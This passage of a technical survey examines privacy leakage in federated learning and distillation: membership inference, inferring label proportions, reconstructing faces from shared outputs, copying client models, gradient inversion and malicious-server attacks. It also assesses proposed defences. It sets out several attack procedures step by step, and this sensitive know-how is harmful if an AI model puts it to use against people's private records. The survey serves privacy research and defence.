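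A client might notice one of its own private records among the public examples and withhold its output for that record. Shi and colleagues tested two ways around this in the co-op attack on CIFAR-10 at α = 10. In the first, the server trains a copy of the client's model on the outputs it does receive, then queries the copy about the target. This identified 4.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the second, the server sends the client slightly altered versions of the target, which identified 4.2%. The attack identified 20% to 22% when clients did not withhold these outputs, so withholding them removed most of the leak but not all.

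The server may be able to infer a target's membership from outputs on examples that don't resemble it. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) trained teacher models on one part of CIFAR-10 and collected their outputs on another part, after removing near-duplicates. One target was a photograph of a red parrot, labelled "bird". From a model's outputs on ten other photographs, the attack inferred with 73% accuracy whether the parrot had been in the training data. Only two of the ten showed birds, but most of the others showed objects of a similar red, which a model trained on the parrot was slightly more likely to classify as birds.

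To find such traces, the attacker trains thousands of shadow models and looks for the examples whose outputs differ most between models trained with and without the target. It then combines the evidence from those examples, using each one's score for the target's label ("bird") rather than for its own. The attack did no better than chance until it used these two refinements, which let it find about 0.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Few training examples are as exposed as the parrot, but their owners cannot tell which public photographs are revealing, so they cannot know which outputs to withhold.

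### Leakage through a distilled model

In the hybrid design, and for anyone who receives only the finished model, the outputs have been used to train a student model. By the post-processing rule, the student cannot contain more information about the private data than those outputs do, but it can make the information easier to extract. Jagielski and colleagues' attacks worked better on the student than on the outputs alone.

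Distillation lowered the attack's average success but gave some examples almost no protection. Compared with attacking the teacher directly, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points for 5% of the CIFAR-10 examples, and by less than 4 points for the same share of Texas-100, a set of hospital records. Near-duplicates of private examples in the student's training data increased the leakage, so removing them is a simple precaution.

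Language models show a similar pattern. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) trained teacher models on 5,500 private instructions and answers, then used six methods to distil them into students with 5,500 different ones. The best attacks on some students scored a random member above a random non-member 83% of the time. The researchers conclude that none of the six methods protects the private data. Distillation was much more effective against confident identification. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of members found, averaged over seven attacks, fell from 18% for the GPT-2 teacher to about 1.6% for its students.

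Soft labels, meaning full sets of output probabilities, can also pass on memorised facts that the student has never encountered. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, had a GPT-2 model memorise 6,000 strings of random numbers, each assigned at random to one of 1,000 classes so that there was no general pattern to learn. Students trained on its outputs for 20%, 50% and 80% of the strings correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the remaining strings, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

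A linear classifier shows how outputs on some memorised examples can reveal the labels of others. With two classes and 1,600 input values, it has 1,600 unknown weights and can memorise random labels for nearly twice as many examples. Each output score gives one equation for the weights. If the classifier has memorised 2,000 examples, its scores on 1,600 of them determine every weight, and the weights then give the labels of the remaining 400. In Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments at about this size, students given the outputs on 80% of the memorised examples recovered at least 99% of the other labels. Outputs on unrelated public examples may reveal much less about the memorised labels.

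The result is milder for natural text. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) counted a text as memorised if a model given its first 50 tokens reproduced the next 50 exactly. A model trained normally on a million web texts memorised 0.17% of them, while a student of the same size, distilled from a larger teacher, memorised 0.07%. The teacher had memorised 1,955 texts that the normally trained model had not, and the student memorised only 18 of those. The student trained on the same texts as its teacher, so the study does not test distillation through a public dataset. It also counts only exact copying, which misses the weaker traces that membership attacks use.

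### Sending less

Clients could upload less than a full set of probabilities for each public example. If they send only the average output for each label, as in the scheme of Jeong and colleagues, the server has no public examples among which to plant a target. Shao and colleagues rated this design as more robust than FedMD, but they did not attack it. They knew of no method for reconstructing data from such averages, and they assumed that an attacker trying to infer membership would guess at random.

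The server can learn some private information from these averages without an elaborate attack. A client with no examples of a label has no average to send for it, so the server learns that the label is missing unless the client sends a made-up average. If a hospital has a single scan showing a rare disease, its average for that label is the model's output on that scan.

Sending only the most likely class removes the small probabilities, which carry much of the memorised information. When Behrens and Zdeborová deleted even the smallest of 100 probabilities from each soft label, students that would otherwise have matched the teacher recovered noticeably fewer held-out examples. Jagielski and colleagues varied the temperature, which at low values puts nearly all the probability on the top class. When they lowered it from 4 to 0.1, attacks on the student identified about a quarter as many of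 the teacher's training examples, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Neither experiment tested a server that receives only the top class. Such a server could still estimate a client's label proportions by counting predictions. If the client's model labels 45 out of 100 public horse images as cats, it probably trained on a lot of cats. Bai and colleagues also list membership attacks that need only the predicted label, though these target centrally trained models.

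For text, sending only the chosen output can leak more than sending probabilities, because the output may itself be private text. Borkar and colleagues found that students trained on the teacher's generated text picked up 50 of the texts that only the teacher had memorised, while students trained on soft labels picked up 18. Zhang and colleagues also found that training on generated text usually leaked more than the other methods at low false-positive rates.

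Limiting the number of rounds helps very little. Shi and colleagues obtained their membership results from the first round alone. The distillation-based attack became weaker in later rounds and then levelled off, while the accuracy of the co-op attack and of the label-proportion estimates stayed roughly constant. Using fewer public examples also made little difference. With DS-FL on CIFAR-10 at α = 1, the distillation-based attack found 32% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% when clients answered 10,000 public examples, and 29% when they answered 5,000.

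The amount of training before each upload mattered more. In the same setting, reducing the number of passes clients made through their private data from six to two lowered the share of members the membership attack found from 15.4% to 8.1% and raised the divergence of the label estimates from 0.09 to 0.15. But those passes are also how a client's model learns the information it contributes to the others.

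## Rebuilding images and copying models from shared outputs

A server can use a client's outputs on public examples to train a network that turns outputs back into pictures of the client's private data, or to train a copy of the client's model.

### Drawing a face from two sets of outputs

Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023), in *Breaching FedMD*, attacked face-recognition systems, in which each class is one person. Their paired-logits attack needs a particular kind of public dataset. It must contain clear photographs of strangers, and also altered photographs of the people whose clear photographs are private. In the tests, the altered photographs showed these people masked, blurred or much younger. The server otherwise follows the protocol, and the attack runs as follows:

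1. The server trains its own model on the public dataset and records that model's outputs on the clear photographs of strangers.
2. Each client uploads its outputs on the same photographs, as usual.
3. For each client, the server trains an inversion network, which takes both sets of probabilities for a photograph and tries to draw the photograph. The server can correct the drawings because it has the originals.
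4. To draw a private person j, the server gives the network the pair of outputs that it would expect from a clear photograph of j.
5. The server doesn't know which client holds photographs of j, so it makes one picture per client. It keeps a picture that has little noise and differs from the rest.

Step 4 relies on a gap in confidence. The client trained on clear photographs of j and should recognise another with near certainty. The server's model has only had altered photographs of j, so it should be unsure. Takahashi and colleagues therefore choose the two outputs that maximise

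Q = p_client(j) + p_server(j) + α · H(p_server),

where H is the entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly. The best client output gives j a probability of 1. With J classes, the best server output gives j

e^(1/α) / (J − 1 + e^(1/α))

and divides the rest equally. At α = 5, the value in the experiments, and with 1,000 people, j gets 0.122% and everyone else 0.100%.

These inputs are the same for every client, so they carry no private information. Any private information in a reconstructed picture must have come through the inversion network, which the server trained on the client's outputs for photographs of strangers. If the client's model gives j slightly more probability whenever a stranger has a heavy beard, the network can learn to draw j with a beard. This would explain why the attack on FedMD generally succeeded more often at a higher temperature, which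 enlarges the small probabilities.

### How often the attack drew the right person

The tests used three collections of faces, each with 200 private people. LAG has photographs of celebrities as youths and adults, LFW has faces with digitally added masks, and FaceScrub has some photographs that the researchers blurred. They counted a rebuilt picture as a success if its structural similarity to the average of the target person's private photographs was higher than to the average for any other private person or to any average of public photographs.

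The table shows the percentage of people for whom the attack succeeded with ten clients. The figures in brackets are for an earlier method that inverts a single set of outputs instead of a pair. FedGEMS is a variant in which the server trains a larger model and sends back that model's outputs.

| System | FaceScrub | LAG | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedMD | 74.5 (7.0) | 63.5 (0.0) | 79.0 (10.0) |
| DS-FL | 62.5 (2.0) | 15.0 (6.5) | 15.5 (17.5) |
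| FedGEMS | 20.0 (0.5) | 26.5 (0.0) | 71.5 (9.5) |

A server that drew the same face for everyone would succeed for at most one person in 200 (0.5%), so even the weakest of these results is far above chance. The new attack did slightly worse than the earlier one against DS-FL on LFW, although Takahashi and colleagues write that it did better in all settings. DS-FL's public photographs have no labels, so the server can't use the altered photographs to guess at each person's face. The researchers suggest that FedGEMS's repeated training on labelled public photographs made the clients' models depend less on their private photographs.

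Most of the information came from the client's outputs. When the inversion network received only these, the attack on FedMD succeeded for 55.5% of people on FaceScrub, 57.0% on LAG and 71.5% on LFW. Adding the server's outputs raised these figures to 70.0%, 65.5% and 76.5%. With a smaller public dataset, the success rate fell from 63.5% to 47.4% on LAG, but by only two to six percentage points on the other collections.

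### A likeness of a person or a copy of a photograph

The success test compares each reconstructed image with an average of several photographs, so an image can pass without matching any of them. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that their method produces a representative image of each class, not an accurate copy of a training image. In face recognition, this still reveals personal information because each class is a person. If the classes were "healthy" and "tumour", the same attack would at best produce a typical tumour scan, which discloses little about any patient.

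Some of the likeness also came from public data. The server used image-editing networks to remove masks from public photographs, sharpen blurred faces or age young ones, and then adjusted its reconstructions to resemble the results. The edited photographs were made without the client's outputs, yet they were closer to the private photographs than the attack's reconstructions from FedMD were. On LFW, their structural similarity to the private photographs was 0.92, compared with 0.48 for the reconstructions. The figures were 0.86 and 0.56 on FaceScrub, and 0.48 and 0.36 on LAG. The attack on FedMD succeeded for all 200 people in LFW when the server relied most heavily on the edited photographs, but much of that success may reflect good mask removal.

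The figures of 70.0%, 65.5% and 76.5% are better evidence of a leak, because in those runs the server didn't make its reconstructions resemble the edited photographs. Takahashi and colleagues also show an example in which the picture made from the right client's outputs stood out from nearly all of the other clients' pictures. A server that can tell which client stands out learns which one holds that person's photographs. If the clients are clinics, this could matter more than the picture, since the server already has a photograph of the person in a mask.

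Structural similarity was a poor indicator of whether the attack had reconstructed the right person's face. On FaceScrub, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 5 increased the success rate against FedMD from 38.5% to 87.5%, while the average similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.45. A smooth, generic face is fairly similar to anyone's average photograph, even though it doesn't identify a particular person.

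### Planting generated images in the public dataset

A later attack does without altered photographs of the target people, but the server has to break the protocol. Xiao, Yang and colleagues, in *Privacy Leakage from Logits Attack and Its Defense in Federated Distillation*, let the server add generated images to the public dataset and use the client's outputs to improve them. The server wants to know how to change an image x so that the client's model scores it more like the target class. It can't compute this gradient without the model's parameters, so it estimates it by sending slightly altered copies of the image:

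gradient ≈ (1/m) · Σ d · [f(x + εuᵢ) − f(x)] / ε · uᵢ, summed over i = 1 to m.

Here f is the quantity the server calculates from the client's outputs, d is the number of pixel values, each uᵢ is a random direction of length 1, and ε is a small step, unrelated to the ε of differential privacy. The experiments used 5 to 20 directions, far fewer than the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit, so each estimate is rough, but the server can repeat it over many rounds. In these rounds the server also returns the client's own outputs in place of the average. Because it changes what it sends, the server is not honest-but-curious in the usual sense, although Xiao and colleagues call it semi-honest.

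In one test, the public dataset contained no examples of the digits that the target client held, but the server's generator still learned to generate recognisable 0s, 1s and 6s. Xiao and colleagues compared the generated and private images using features from a trained neural network. The cosine similarity, which is at most 1, was 0.96 for digits, 0.92 for clothing and 0.95 for faces. Random noise, the baseline, scored between −0.62 and −0.33. 0s written by other people would have been a more informative baseline, because they might score as highly as the generated ones. The researchers also kept training until the generated images met their requirements, and a real attacker might not know when to stop. They concede that the attack has trouble fully reproducing the raw data, so this too is evidence that an attacker can generate images resembling a class, not that it can recover individual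 records.

Adding Laplace noise to the outputs did not reliably stop the attack. Xiao and colleagues propose that clients instead send their K most likely labels for each public image, with a weight for each label equal to its probability divided by the highest probability. The server combines the clients' labels and weights into one set of soft labels. With K between 3 and 5, clients' average accuracy was 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points higher than with FedMD.

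The weights reveal much of the information the scheme is meant to hide. Suppose a client's model gives three classes probabilities of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.05, and the other classes share the remaining 0.03. The client sends weights of 1, 0.15 and 0.0625. The server divides each by their sum and gets 0.82, 0.12 and 0.05, almost the original probabilities. In the test of the defence, the attack used the combined soft labels and failed to produce recognisable digits. But the server also receives each client's own labels and weights, and could attack those.

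### Training a copy of a client's model

The attack in Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, requires much less of the public dataset. The server does not choose the public images, has no labels for them, and knows neither the client's type of model nor how its private data is distributed. It only keeps the outputs that the client uploads. In round T, it computes a weighted average of the client's recent outputs on each public image:

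p̂ = Σ (t/Z) · pₜ, summed over t = T − T₀ to T,

where pₜ is the client's output in round t, and Z is the sum of the round numbers, which makes the weights add up to 1. The server then trains its own model to reproduce p̂.

The main experiments used T₀ = 3, which covers four rounds. In round 10 the weights are 7/34, 8/34, 9/34 and 10/34, or about 21%, 24%, 26% and 29%. By round 30 they are all within about a percentage point of 25%, so the formula is close to a plain average.

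Ten clients took part in each test. They shared 300 images of handwritten characters in the first test and 10,000 photographs of house numbers in the second. The table gives the accuracy of the client's model, then that of the copy, on further images from the private collection. The two noise rows also use public images from that collection.

| Protection | Handwriting: client / copy | House numbers: client / copy |
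|---|---|---|
| None, with public images from the same collection | 83.43% / 83.79% | 71.11% / 71.25% |
| Public images from another collection | 82.97% / 82.68% | 53.57% / 53.78% |
| A single upload | 68.23% / 67.18% | 63.41% / 62.49% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.68% / 74.79% | 65.89% / 65.61% |
| Laplace noise | 75.65% / 75.53% | 65.22% / 67.64% |

For house numbers, the other collection was CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles. The copy was much less accurate in that test, but so was the client's own model, because the client also learns from the public images. The unrelated images therefore did not create an accuracy gap between the two models.

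The copy also performed about as well as the client's model when the clients held uneven mixes of labels and when the client used a different network. When the client used AlexNet, a larger and older image classifier, its model scored 75.10% and the copy scored 75.33%. In some tests the copy beat the client's model by more than the variation between runs. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the known tendency of a student model to generalise better than its teacher when the two have similar networks.

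Averaging outputs over several rounds raised the copy's accuracy on house numbers from 68.99% to 71.25%. Wan and colleagues explain that recent outputs give the server several views of the same model. Part of the advantage may have another cause, because even with a single upload, and so no earlier outputs to average, their method scored about two points higher than an attack that used only the last round.

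Accuracy also doesn't measure how closely the copy resembles this particular client's model. Two models that are both 71% accurate can make different mistakes, and could in principle agree on as few as 42% of images. In the main tests, all ten clients had the same mix of data, and the system is designed to share what they have learned. A server could therefore train a fairly good classifier on the average outputs it already sends to every client. Wan and colleagues don't compare the copy with such a classifier.

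### Noise that damages the client and the copy together

Gaussian noise lowered the client model's accuracy on handwriting from 83.43% to 74.68%, and the copy's from 83.79% to 74.79%. The copy got worse because the model it imitated did, so the server still ended up with a model as accurate as the client's.

With Laplace noise on house numbers, the copy did better than the client, losing 3.6 points while the client lost 5.9. The server benefits from averaging four rounds with nearly equal weights, which halves the standard deviation of independent noise. Training on thousands of noisy outputs also averages out some of the noise, and even the attack that used only the last round slightly outperformed the client.

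Wan and colleagues call both defences differential privacy, but they give the noise scale, 0.01, rather than an ε. The results therefore show how this amount of noise affected accuracy. A differential privacy guarantee would first need a limit on how far one record can change the outputs.

### Perturbing the most damaging class score

Wan and colleagues' own defence, FedLP, concentrates the noise where it should disturb the copying most. In each round, the client draws one random number Z from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For each class j in turn, it works out what would happen if it added Z to the score for j on every public image:

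p′ = p + Z · eⱼ,

where eⱼ is a list with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The client can't inspect the server's copy, so it uses its own model from the previous round as a stand-in. It calculates how much the change would alter the gradients of that model, picks the class with the largest effect, and uploads the altered scores.

Wan and colleagues plot the client's loss of accuracy against the accuracy of the copy for different amounts of noise. On handwriting, when each defence had reduced the copy's accuracy to 70%, the client lost about eight points less with FedLP than with Gaussian or Laplace noise. FedLP's trade-off was the best of the defences they tried, but the client still lost a lot of accuracy. On house numbers, when the copy's accuracy fell from about 71% to 61%, the client's fell by about 12 points to about 59%, slightly below the copy's.

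The server could probably remove most of this noise, because in each round the client adds the same number to every public image's score for the class it changes. If two images score 2.1 and 0.4 for the digit 7 and the client adds 3 to that class, the server receives 5.1 and 3.4, which still differ by 1.7. The noise therefore hides only which class the client changed and by how much. If the client's average score for one class jumps compared with the previous round or with other clients, the server can estimate the change and subtract it. Wan and colleagues tested FedLP against their original copying attack, which makes no such correction.

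For the same reason, FedLP gives no differential privacy guarantee. An attacker can recover the exact differences between the model's scores on any two public images, and one private record may have changed those differences.

Three theorems accompany the defence. The first gives an approximation, for small Z, of how much the noise changes the stand-in model's gradients. The second shows that small noise in the chosen class changes them on average at least as much as noise spread over all classes with the same expected total size. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a larger change in the gradients does not directly determine how good the copy will be. The third theorem concerns the probabilities that the clients learn from. It bounds the expected divergence between the original and the perturbed probabilities:

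E[D(softmax(p)‖softmax(p′))] ≤ σ²/4.

At σ = 0.01, the bound is 0.000025. Wan and colleagues present it as support for the defence's usefulness to clients, who can still learn from outputs that barely change. But the attacking server trains its copy on the same perturbed outputs, so the bound applies equally to its training data. None of the theorems limits the copy's accuracy or what it reveals about a record.

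A separate theorem about the attack, which Wan and colleagues describe as a bound on the privacy risk, has a similar limitation. Let a fraction a of the public images come from the private collection and the rest from elsewhere. For any model h, the theorem states that

|error on the public mixture − error on private data| ≤ (1 − a)(d/2 + λ),

where d measures how different the two sources are and λ is the combined error of the best single model for both. At a = 1 the right-hand side is zero, because both errors refer to the same kind of data. This doesn't mean that the copy is accurate. A copy that is wrong on 40% of the public images would also be wrong on 40% of the private ones. The theorem limits the gap between two error rates, so it can help predict whether a copy that works on public data will work on private data, but it does not bound leakage.

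### A copied model and an exposed record

Wan and colleagues measure "privacy loss" by the copy's accuracy on test images that the client did not train on. This accuracy measures how well the copy does the client's task. A server that trained a good classifier on its own labelled photographs of house numbers would therefore have a high "privacy loss" even if it had received nothing from the client.

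Even when the server has copied the client's model, the copy's accuracy can be a poor measure of how much private data is exposed. Suppose a hospital trains an accurate model with a strong differential privacy guarantee for each patient. A perfect copy would be a serious loss if the hospital sells access to the model, but the guarantee would still hold because copying is post-processing. Another hospital might have a poor model that has memorised one patient's unusual scan. A copy of that model would score badly but could still help an attacker identify the patient. A good copy can also lack the original's extra confidence on individual records, and the membership attack of Shi and colleagues requires this.

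An attacker who has a copy of a model can query it without limit, unnoticed, and read its internal values. Wan and colleagues mention membership inference and gradient-based attacks as possible next steps, but they report results only for the copy's accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues point out that an attacker with a stolen copy is in the same position as someone attacking a distilled student model.

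They tested two ways of using such a copy for membership inference. In the first, the attacker trains shadow models of the original and uses them to interpret the copy's confidence on the target. In the second, the attacker also distils each shadow model into a student, so that the comparison models are made the same way as the copy. The second method requires the examples used for the copying. A server in federated distillation already has these, but it would still need data similar to the client's to train the shadow models. Records that were easy to detect in the original model also tended to be easy to detect in the copy, so protecting the original should help protect records in the copy.

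How much a copy exposes depends on how the attacker trains it. Zhang and colleagues tested six distillation methods and found that the best attacks ranked a random member above a random non-member 64% to 83% of the time, depending on the method. The students could also reproduce 11.35% of the private examples that their teachers had memorised. Membership attacks worked better on brainstorming and creative writing, while extracting exact text worked better on classification and on questions that came with a passage containing the answer.

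A copied model can also pass one leakage test and fail another. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied a form of distillation in which the student writes its own text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher had extra information from private records when it produced those probabilities. The student's error on a fixed reference answer often gave little evidence that the teacher had received a given record. The researchers then had the student write new answers and compared its token probabilities with the highest ones from reference models trained without that record. This comparison revealed which records the teacher had received.

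The owner of the original model can reduce some of this exposure in advance. Borkar and colleagues found that they could predict which texts were at high risk of memorisation, and that removing those texts before distillation substantially lowered how much the student memorised. The owner has to test individual records to judge whether such a step has worked, because the copy's overall accuracy may hardly change.

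## What shared parameters and gradients reveal

In federated learning, the server can often get the same information from clients' parameters as from their gradients. If a client takes a single training step, the server can compute the exact gradient by subtracting the parameters it receives from those it sent and dividing by the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In some layers, that gradient contains a copy of the private example.

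### The exact leak in a linear layer

Each neuron in a linear layer multiplies its inputs x by a list of weights w and adds a number called the bias, giving z = w·x + b. In most modern networks it then passes z on if z is positive and passes on zero otherwise. Training computes an error term e for the neuron, which measures how much the model's final error would change if z rose slightly. Raising the first weight by a small amount changes z by that amount times the first input, while raising the bias changes z by the amount itself. The gradients are therefore

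weights: e · x, bias: e.

Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the layer's input x, which is the private record if the layer is the first in the network. Suppose x = (0.2, 0.9) and the error term e = 0.5. The client uploads a weight gradient of (0.1, 0.45) and a bias gradient of 0.5, and the server computes 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The server doesn't need the error term or the learning rate, because any common factor cancels. The division fails only if this example leaves the neuron inactive or gives it an error term of zero, and then another neuron in the layer will usually work.

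Clients normally average gradients over a batch of examples, which blurs this leak. Suppose the batch also contains (0.8, 0.1), with an error term of 0.3. The average weight gradient is (0.17, 0.24) and the average bias gradient is 0.4, so the division gives (0.425, 0.6), which matches neither example. As Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, explain, the result is always a weighted sum of the examples that activate the neuron:

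Σ αⱼxⱼ, where αⱼ = eⱼ / Σ eₖ.

Here the weights are 0.625 and 0.375, so the server has something like a mixup image with unknown proportions. But each neuron has its own error terms and responds to its own subset of the batch, so a layer with 1,000 neurons can give the server up to 1,000 different blends of the same examples. Diana and colleagues cite attacks by honest-but-curious servers that use these blends to recover batches of up to 200 examples exactly. These attacks work only when the batch is smaller than the number of values in each example. A small colour photograph has 3,072 values, so image batches easily meet this condition, but a table of personal records may have only a dozen columns.

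### Label proportions from the output layer

The output layer has one bias for each class. With the usual classification loss, the gradient of that bias, averaged over the client's data, is

∂L/∂bₖ = (average predicted probability of class k) − (share of examples with label k).

Reisser, Louizos and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Mixture of Experts*, point out that a newly initialised model gives each of C classes a probability of about 1/C. If pₖ is the share of examples with label k, the gradient is then 1/C − pₖ, and the server can calculate

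pₖ = 1/C − ∂L/∂bₖ.

The paper prints the gradient with the opposite sign, which doesn't fit a loss that training minimizes. For a client with 60% cats, 30% trucks and 10% horses, the three gradients are −0.267, 0.033 and 0.233. Subtracting each from 0.333 returns the exact proportions.

Reisser and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, divided unevenly among 100 clients. When each client took one step on all its data, the server's estimates almost matched the true proportions. The estimates were less accurate when clients took about eight steps on smaller batches, but the researchers still call the leakage "remarkable". They show the results only as bar charts, which are hard to compare with the label estimates from federated distillation. Later in training, the model's predictions are no longer uniform, so the server must estimate their average before using the formula.

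Unlike the attacks on model outputs, this one needs no public dataset. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on shared gradients, reports that newer methods can count the examples of each class in a client's data, even after several batches. The labels are private in themselves, and they also help an attacker reconstruct the images. Most of the reconstruction attacks below assume that the server already has the labels.

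### Gradient matching

In a deep network, a server usually can't reach the original image by division, so it searches for an image that would have produced the same gradient. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* introduced this method in 2019. It works as follows:

1. The server starts with an image of random noise and a label.
2. It runs this dummy example through the model that the client used and computes the gradient.
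3. It measures the distance between this gradient and the one the client uploaded.
4. It works out how changing each pixel would reduce the distance, adjusts the pixels slightly and returns to step 2, usually thousands of times.

In symbols, the server looks for the dummy image x′ that minimises

d(∇L(x′, y), g) + λR(x′),

where g is the client's gradient, y is the label, d is a distance and R is a penalty on images that look unnatural.

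The original attack measured the straight-line distance between the two gradients, had no penalty and targeted small, shallow networks. A 2020 attack compared only the gradients' directions and penalised large differences between neighbouring pixels, which made it work on deeper networks and larger images. Other attacks added statistics that some networks compute from each batch. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) observe in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that the basic objective has hardly changed since 2019 and that most improvements came from giving the attacker more favourable conditions.

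One such improvement is a generative prior. The server adjusts the input to an image generator trained on similar data, instead of adjusting the pixels directly, so every candidate looks realistic. This makes the search much smaller, but the realistic detail may come from the generator and not from the client's image. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, found that searching a fixed generator's inputs recovers an image with similar content, not the original. Du and colleagues found that a generator trained on ImageNet photographs did badly on other kinds of image, such as cartoon guitars.

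A convincing reconstruction can also miss the private part of an image. When Du and colleagues attacked photographs of clocks, they recovered the outlines but not the time. In other photographs, they recovered the background but not the numbers or text.

### Batch size, local steps and starting parameters

Du and colleagues measured how reconstruction gets worse when clients take several training steps before uploading. The table gives the LPIPS distance between the private and reconstructed images, where a lower value means the images are more similar.

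| Private images | Search over | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 from CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| 4 from CIFAR-10 | Generator inputs | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.198 |
| 8 from CIFAR-100 | Pixels | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.227 |
| 8 from CIFAR-100 | Generator inputs | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.121 | 0.185 |

They treat any distance above 0.1 as unrecognisable, and by that standard every attack had failed by the fourth step. The server receives only the total change, which adds up gradients computed at several sets of parameters, and it doesn't receive the intermediate parameters. Real clients often have thousands of examples and take far more than eight steps.

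Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NL-SME*, recovered some of what these extra steps hide. Their attack looks for two nearby sets of parameters at which the average gradient of the dummy images best matches the total change, rather than replaying the client's training. On CIFAR-100 this raised PSNR by 4.65 dB over the method it builds on, equivalent to cutting the squared error to about a third. The server had to know the labels, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps.

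Larger batches and larger images also make the attack harder. Du and colleagues tried batches of 1 to 100 images at resolutions from 32×32 to 512×512, and found that attacks worked well only below 64×64 pixels and 30 images. They also proved that if a batch has more pixel values than the model has parameters, a different batch can produce exactly the same gradient. The classifier of Jeong and colleagues has 1,199,648 parameters, so a batch would need more than 1,530 handwritten digits to meet this condition. Attacks on real networks fail well below this limit because the search gets stuck. Even above the limit, the other batch might not look like digits, in which case an attacker could rule it out.

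Guo and colleagues proved an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of both the batch size and the number of pixels. They use this to explain why attacks work less well on larger batches and images. But the bound is on the total distance over the whole batch, which grows with the square root of the number of values even when the average error per pixel stays the same. The proof also assumes that the search has a single best solution and can't get stuck anywhere else, which is rarely true of neural networks. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that attacks deteriorate.

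A model's starting parameters can strongly affect how well an attacker reconstructs training images from its gradients. In *Cracking Federated Privacy*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues ran the 2020 attack on a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with 20 photographs from CIFAR-10. The average PSNR was 37.9 dB when the starting parameters came from a uniform distribution and 22.7 dB when they came from a normal distribution. Gradients with more zeros tended to give worse reconstructions.

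Their own attack first matches the direction of the gradient, with extra weight on nonzero entries, and then matches the sizes of the entries. In the difficult cases it raised PSNR from 25.4 to as much as 47.7 dB, at which the typical error is about one grey level out of 255. The server was honest-but-curious, saw a single round and had no batch statistics or similar images.

The results of Zhu and colleagues weaken two of the more reassuring findings of Du and colleagues. Du and colleagues concluded that gradient matching works only early in training, but Zhu and colleagues recovered fine detail throughout training. Du and colleagues also found that simple compression, such as rounding gradients to fewer bits, stopped the attacks they tried. Zhu and colleagues report that another form of compression, deleting the smallest entries of a gradient, leaves substantial leakage unless the client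 deletes enough of them.

### Which models resist an honest-but-curious server

Valadi and colleagues tested newer networks in conditions that strongly favour the attacker. The server had the labels, the client took one training step, and in most tests the batch was a single image. Some of the networks use batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network by their mean and variance. These statistics come from the current batch in training mode and are fixed in inference mode.

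| Model | Private images | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normalising before each convolution | 16 from CIFAR-10 | Recognisable |
| ResNet-18, normalising after each convolution | 16 from CIFAR-10 | No recognisable content |
| Swin-T | 1 at 224×224 | Partly recognisable |
| Swin-T | 2 at 224×224 | Almost entirely noise |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T | 1 at 224×224 | Weak traces of colour |
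| MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 | 1 at 224×224 | Almost entirely noise |
| Swin-T and SwinV2-T, adapted for small images | 1 from CIFAR-10 | Accurate |
| Three object detectors, in training mode | 1 | Noise or weak colour |

The two versions of ResNet-18 have the same size and depth, and differ mainly in the order of operations. The resistant version became vulnerable when clients trained in inference mode. Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is improbable for modern image models in their usual configurations, but they tested only one target image in each setting and excluded attacks that use generative priors or other learned knowledge. They note that an earlier attack with such knowledge reconstructed 224×224 images from transformers, the family that includes ViT-B/16. They also note that common medical-imaging networks resemble the ones they found vulnerable.

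A search for the training image may fail because the gradient lacks the information or because the search was poor. To tell these apart, Valadi and colleagues moved in small steps from random noise to the true image, and checked at each step whether that direction reduced the gradient mismatch more than ten random directions did. For the object detectors in training mode, a random direction did better 88% to 97% of the time, so a search starting from noise had very little to guide it toward the image. This is much stronger evidence that the gradient lacks usable information than a failed attack would be.

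The same check doesn't explain the results for large photographs. At 224×224, the direction towards the true image always beat the random directions, even for models that resisted the attack, because the random directions were too weak. Those results are therefore ordinary failed attacks. Failed attacks can also be misleading. In inference mode, the attack on one of the detectors, YOLOv8-nano, produced a uniform image with standard precision but faint, visible structure with double precision.

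Such assessments affect real projects. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Valadi and colleagues report that the Swedish privacy regulator found the model weights might expose personal information through attacks of this kind, and the providers did not extend the project. Valadi and colleagues consider Swedish policy more favourable now. But the evidence that modern networks resist reconstruction may not apply to the providers' models, because it comes from images and those models used tables of patient data.

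### Servers that alter the model

Diana and colleagues attack tabular data with a malicious server, which chooses the parameters it sends so that the client's gradient separates its own records. The attack runs over several rounds:

1. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias. Each neuron then responds only to records whose weighted sum is above a certain threshold.
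2. The client computes its gradient on all its records and uploads it.
3. The server rescales the gradients of two neurons with neighbouring thresholds and subtracts one from the other. Records above both thresholds cancel, which leaves only those in between.
4. If one record is left, dividing the weight part by the bias part gives it exactly. If there are several, the server sets more thresholds between the two in the next round.

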